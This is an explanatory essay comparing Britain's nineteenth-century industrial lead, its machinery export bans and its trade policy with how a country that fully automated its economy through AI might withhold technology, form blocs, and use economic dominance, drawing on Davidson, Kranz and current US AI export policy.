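Falling export prices also passed much of the gain from British machines to foreign customers. Britain exported about five times as much cotton cloth in 1850 as in 1815 but earned hardly any more from it. Better spinning and weaving explain only part of the fall in cloth prices, because raw cotton became cheaper and prices in general fell after the Napoleonic Wars. Still, people in India, Turkey and Latin America could buy far more cloth for the same money. Foreign spinners and weavers lost their customers, and on Bairoch's figures South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750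 to 2.8% in 1880.

Britain tried to keep its techniques at home. A law of 1718 punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and later laws banned the export of textile machinery and many other tools, but they were poorly enforced. Samuel Slater, who had trained in one of the new cotton mills, left England in 1789 without revealing his trade, and within two years he had a working spinning mill in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills and then had a mechanic build a power loom in Massachusetts. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, began making textile machines in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his son John's works later supplied steam engines and locomotives to much of the continent.

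In 1824 Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers' emigration. It allowed some machinery exports under licence from 1825 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Textile manufacturers had wanted to keep the machinery ban because it handicapped their foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell abroad and complained that Belgian and French firms were taking their orders.

The effect of the bans is hard to see in the figures. Britain's industrial output per head was 2.8 times Germany's in 1830, when most of the restrictions on machines still applied, and 4.3 times Germany's in 1860, 17 years after the last restrictions ended. The lead kept growing because British factories and railways were expanding faster than German ones, not because the Germans lacked machine drawings. Germany caught up later, once it had built its own railways, coal mines and technical schools.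 The bans may have delayed some firms by a few years.

Britain also helped to build industry abroad. In the early 1840s the contractor Thomas Brassey brought thousands of British labourers to France to build the railway from Paris to Rouen. British savers bought the bonds of American, Argentine and Indian railways, and by 1913 Britain owned about £4 billion of foreign assets, more than one and a half times its GDP. The income from these assets was worth nearly a tenth of GDP and raised Britain's share of world income from about 8% to about 9%. But the American railways also enlarged the American economy by opening up farmland and coalfields.

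The United States had more room to grow. Between 1870 and 1913, its population grew from 40 million to 98 million, while Britain's grew from 31 million to 46 million. Faster population growth accounted for about 60% of America's gain on Britain in total output over those years, but only about a third of Germany's gain on Britain.

The rest of the gain came from faster growth in output per head. Broadberry attributes much of this to a shift out of farming that happened later in America and Germany than in Britain. In 1870 about half of American and German workers were still on farms, compared with about a fifth of British workers. If a farm worker produced half as much as other workers, cutting the share of workers on farms from a half to a third would raise output per worker by about 11%, and Britain had already made most of that gain.

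The spread of industrial techniques made a group of countries dominant. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 25% of world output in 1820, 43% in 1870 and 54% in 1913. Their share was 57% in 1950 and fell to 45% by 2001, after much of Asia industrialised. This supports Davidson's view that a bloc is more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest. But even the bloc took about a century to go from a quarter of world output to half, and its share never came near 90%.

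### What economic primacy gave Britain

Britain used its lead to build a navy that no rival could match for most of the nineteenth century. From 1889 it officially aimed to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined, yet it spent only about 3% of its national income on all its armed forces. It also owned more than a third of the world's merchant shipping, and traders in many countries did business in pounds and borrowed in London.

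Better weapons let Britain coerce much larger economies. When it went to war with China in 1839, China's output was several times Britain's. Britain won with its steamships and guns, and China had to open more ports and give up Hong Kong. By 1913 the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land and people. But the East India Company had begun conquering India in the 1750s, before factories had changed the British economy much, so the empire was not simply a result of industrial growth.

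Britain could not make other industrial countries do what it wanted. It removed most of its own tariffs in the 1840s and 1850s and hoped others would follow. Some did for a while, but the United States raised its tariffs during the Civil War and kept them high for decades, and Germany raised its tariffs in 1879. Both built up their industries behind those tariffs while selling freely in Britain. When Germany began to build a large battle fleet around 1900, Britain could only build more ships and look for allies. It fought the First World War in a coalition against Germany, whose economy was slightly larger than Britain's.

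### What full automation would change

Population limited Britain, but it would limit an automating country much less, because that country could build machines to do the work. A rival would therefore gain less from immigration and high birth rates than the United States did. The main rivals would be the countries that could build machines, power plants and mines fastest.

Automation would also affect more of the economy than industrialization did. Britain made 23% of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 but only about 9% of total world output, because most output was food, housing and services that machines had barely changed. A leader that automated everything would have an advantage in farming, building and medicine too. If people still did some of this work, the leader's position would be closer to Britain's, with a large share of a few industries whose prices were falling.

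An automated economy would grow faster than industrial Britain did, so a lead of months could matter as much as Britain's lead of decades. But copying could also speed up. Samuel Slater had to memorize the design of a spinning mill and sail to America with that knowledge, whereas a stolen AI model could be sent across the Atlantic in hours.

Other parts of the British experience would apply whether people or machines do the work. An automating leader's exports would still get cheaper as it made more of them, and it might still need foreign materials, as Lancashire's mills did in the cotton famine. Its machine makers would probably want to sell robots abroad, as Britain's did with looms, and its investors would look for good sites in other countries. Foreign governments could tax imports to protect their own industries. Britain had about a century between its first factories and its loss of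 first place to decide how to respond. At growth rates of 18% or more, a leader and its rivals would have to decide within a few years.

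## Whether a leader would hold others back, and what dominance would give it

A country that automated first would face the same conflict that divided Britain's machine makers and textile manufacturers. Selling AI and robots abroad would make it richer immediately, but would also spread its techniques and reduce its later share of world output.

Suppose the leader starts out producing 25 of the world's 100 units of output. If it sells its technology freely, every country grows by 20% a year. If it withholds the technology, it grows by 15% a year and the others by 5%.

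| Year | Leader's output if it sells | Its share | Leader's output if it withholds | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25% | 25 | 25% |
| 10 | 155 | 25% | 101 | 45% |
| 20 | 958 | 25% | 409 | 67% |

After 20 years of withholding, the leader has two thirds of world output but less than half the income it could have had. At these steady rates, the loss keeps growing. Davidson expects the loss to be brief because he expects growth to accelerate.

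In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he adds that the withholding country might also end up richer than if it sold. If growth stopped at a ceiling of 10,000 units for the whole world, a 67% share from withholding would be worth 6,700, and a 25% share from selling would be worth 2,500. But free trade might raise the ceiling, as it does with today's technology. In this example, selling would leave the leader better off if trade made the ceiling more than about 2.7 times as high.

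### Why companies would sell

Suppose an American company can sell a German manufacturer an AI system for $10 billion. Other German firms would then learn something about how to build one. Davidson calls this an externality, a gain to people outside the deal who pay nothing for it. The company collects the $10 billion, but the United States as a whole ends up with a smaller share of future output. If the company refused, a competitor would make the sale.

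The American government could ban such sales unless other countries also paid for what they learned. Davidson thinks both sides could gain from this in principle, and that the United States could still pull ahead. But someone would have to bargain for all the foreign firms at once, and the two sides would have to agree on a price for knowledge the buyers hadn't yet seen. He thinks this would take very impressive coordination.

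A government would also need public support. Davidson expects many Americans to dislike a policy that shut out other democracies and made everyone poorer, themselves included. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* describes existing bipartisan worries about AI's effects on living costs, jobs and the environment, which have led some states to resist new data centres. Friendship with other democracies would not necessarily prevent such a policy, however. In 2025 the United States put new tariffs on Canada, Japan and the European Union, though the administration promised that these would make Americans richer.

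### Who might try

Davidson still thinks the most likely candidate is a bloc of the United States and its allies, driven by security or ideology to outgrow authoritarian countries. The bloc needs half of world output, and his figures give it only 50.5%. The United States has about 25%, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little over 2%. At purchasing power parity, the countries on his list produce little more than a third of world output.

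Companies in every member country would also want to sell to the other side. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, and the sales came to light only years later. American officials believed the equipment helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers.

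A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to hold other countries back. Davidson reasons that such a group would want power for its own sake, and that obedient AI systems could run the government and much of the economy for it. The group could then block any sale it liked without facing voters. But it would probably lose the country's allies, so the country would have to produce more than half of world output by itself.

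Davidson's other candidate is a bloc led by China, if China came to lead in AI. The Chinese government has more control over what companies sell than the American government does. But Chinese companies now publish many of their best models, and Beijing would have to stop them. China would also need partners. At common prices, China and Russia together produce less than a quarter of world output, so the bloc would have to reach half mostly through China's own growth.

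### If 51 can leave 49 behind

Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25, and the bloc would keep shrinking in this way to 14 people, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. If nobody knew who would be dropped next, a member of the first 51 would have about a 4% chance of being in the last pair. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group ever broke away.

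They might also choose a larger bloc. If a majority can drop everyone else, two people are safe from each other because neither is a majority, but three are not, because two of them could drop the third. Four are safe because dropping one would take the other three, and each of those three would fear being dropped next. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe, so 64 people out of 100 could leave the other 36 behind and stop there. This assumes equal shares and perfect foresight, but it suggests that fear of setting a precedent might not protect the people left out.

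Real countries are far from equal. On Davidson's figures, the United States has 25 of the allied bloc's 50.5 points, so it would need only Australia on its side to outgrow the other allies. If its output then grew slightly faster than theirs, it would not need even Australia. The allies would also have helped weaken the countries they might have turned to for support.

Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. One is that its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though one coup makes another more likely. This is plausible for a government that expects to be out of office before the next split.

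A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, because no smaller group would have an equally strong cause that excluded the rest. Davidson finds this one of the two most convincing reasons. But the communist bloc shows that allies can split despite a shared ideology. In 1960, after Soviet and Chinese leaders fell out, partly over doctrine, the Soviet Union recalled more than a thousand technical experts from China. NATO has lasted longer, but it has had a common rival for most of its history, and a bloc that outgrew its rivals would lose that reason to stay together.

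Members might also use AI to make promises they could not break. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists binding commitments between countries among the possible effects of AGI. One way to make such commitments might be to give every member its own copies of the best models and enough chips to run them. But members would still have to trust whoever made the replacement chips and the next models.

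Davidson's other favoured reason applies to a single country, whose government could stop 51% of the economy from breaking away from the other 49%. This holds as long as the government depends on the whole population. If machines did all the work and a few people owned them, the government would depend on those owners for its revenue, and the owners would have less need of everyone else. The reason also doesn't apply to an alliance, which Davidson thinks is more likely than a single country to make the attempt.

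### American policy now and after 1945

The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the White House treats AI exports to friendly countries as a route to dominance. A government that wanted to outgrow its allies would withhold AI from them too.

The US government is subsidising many of the AI sales that Davidson's leader would have to ban. In July 2025 President Trump ordered an AI export programme meant to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies apply to sell complete packages that include chips, data, models and applications. Those accepted get federal loans, government investment and faster licences, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025). The U.S. Department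 of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reports 78 applications.

The programme could bring the United States influence without raising its share of world output. An official at the U.S. Department of Commerce, announcing the call for proposals, said he wanted the world's next AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". A country that ran its hospitals and tax office on American systems would find it hard to oppose the United States, even if its own economy grew quickly.

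American politicians also talk about winning a race. Rendall and his co-authors quote Trump's claim "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Neither sets a target for America's share of world output. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, but warn that American efforts to win could provoke it to start.

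The United States faced a similar choice after the Second World War. At first it held Germany back. In 1946 the occupying powers limited German steel production to 5.8 million tons a year, about a quarter of the pre-war level. American policy soon changed, and under the Marshall Plan the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, a little over 1% of American output each year. Thousands of European managers, engineers and workers toured American factories to learn their methods.

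Between 1950 and 1973, output per head grew by about 4% a year in western Europe and 2.4% in the United States, according to Maddison's figures. The American government accepted a smaller share of world output because it feared that communists would gain power in a poor Europe, and because American firms wanted customers. It also withheld strategic technology from the Soviet bloc, so its policy resembled the one Davidson thinks most likely. But American officials in 1948 had no prospect of permanently outgrowing Europe, so they had less reason to hold it back than an automating leader might have.

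### What a dominant share would buy

A leader with most of the world's income would be the main customer of nearly every exporter. It could set standards for foreign factories and demand political favours in return for access to its market.

The leader could also threaten to stop trading with other countries. In the simple trade model used earlier, with an elasticity of 3, a small country that lost all trade with a leader producing a quarter of world output would lose about a fifth of its real income. If the leader produced 90%, the country would lose about 85%. The model exaggerates both losses because it assumes that people everywhere buy the same mix of goods, but most countries make much of what they use at home. The leader could threaten only countries that still traded with it, so if it had cut off trade to get ahead, it would have given up much of this power.

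Sanctions have often failed to change a government's policy even when the countries imposing them were much richer. In 2022, countries that produced more than half of world output imposed sanctions on Russia and froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia's output fell by less than 2% that year and grew the next, partly because China and India bought its oil. If a leader with 90% of world output imposed sanctions, its target would have far fewer other customers.

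Large armed forces would take only a small share of the leader's output. If American output rose to $800 trillion a year, 1% of it would pay for about three times what the whole world spent on its militaries in 2024. But military spending does not guarantee political control. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after 20 years of war. The leader could avoid casualties by using robots, but it would still need local people's cooperation to govern them.

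Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that economic size would not let a leader dominate countries with nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but both of those countries can threaten nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that deterrence still leaves room for coercion and intense competition. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked the objection. He replied that a leader so far ahead might find a way to disable those weapons, and that if it settled space, Russia and North Korea would eventually hold only a tiny fraction of all resources.

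### What other countries could do early

Other countries have the most bargaining power before the leader can do without them. By Davidson's figures, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce slightly more than the United States. They could agree to share research and keep their markets open to one another, and the Netherlands and Japan would bring equipment that American chipmakers need. They would have to agree before the leader passed half of world output. The leader would probably try to split them by offering separate deals.

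Governments could also extend their targets for domestic supply. The European Union wants its factories to be able to meet at least 40% of its yearly needs for net-zero technologies, such as solar panels, by 2030. Kranz proposes enforcing such targets with tradeable certificates. Importers would hand in one certificate for each unit they brought in, and exporters would receive one for each unit they sold abroad. Imports could then never exceed exports plus any extra certificates the government auctioned. A country that used 100 units and wanted to make at least 80 would auction 20.

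In Kranz's full model, a supplier that depends on the buyer's market can count as more reliable, because cutting off trade would also hurt the supplier. Countries with a strong norm against giving in to threats can set lower targets. He wrote the paper partly with advanced AI in mind, because factories that need few workers could easily move to countries with lower taxes or looser rules. The certificates would work only if governments counted imports correctly, which would be harder for AI services than for steel. Pursuing the targets separately would also be expensive for countries. In his two-country example, uncoordinated tariffs and subsidies end trade in at least half of the products.

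A country without a large economy could still bargain if it supplied something the leader needed. The Council on Foreign Relations expects some countries to keep this kind of leverage by dominating a single input to AI. In return, they could ask for a share of the profits or for data centres on their own soil. The United Arab Emirates is already building a very large data centre with OpenAI and other companies. The UAE and Singapore have some of the highest rates of generative AI use in the world, while the United States ranks 24th, so a country can adopt AI widely without leading its development. But a country that only rents access to AI could lose it when the contract ends, so it would be safer with chips and copies of the models that it could run itself.
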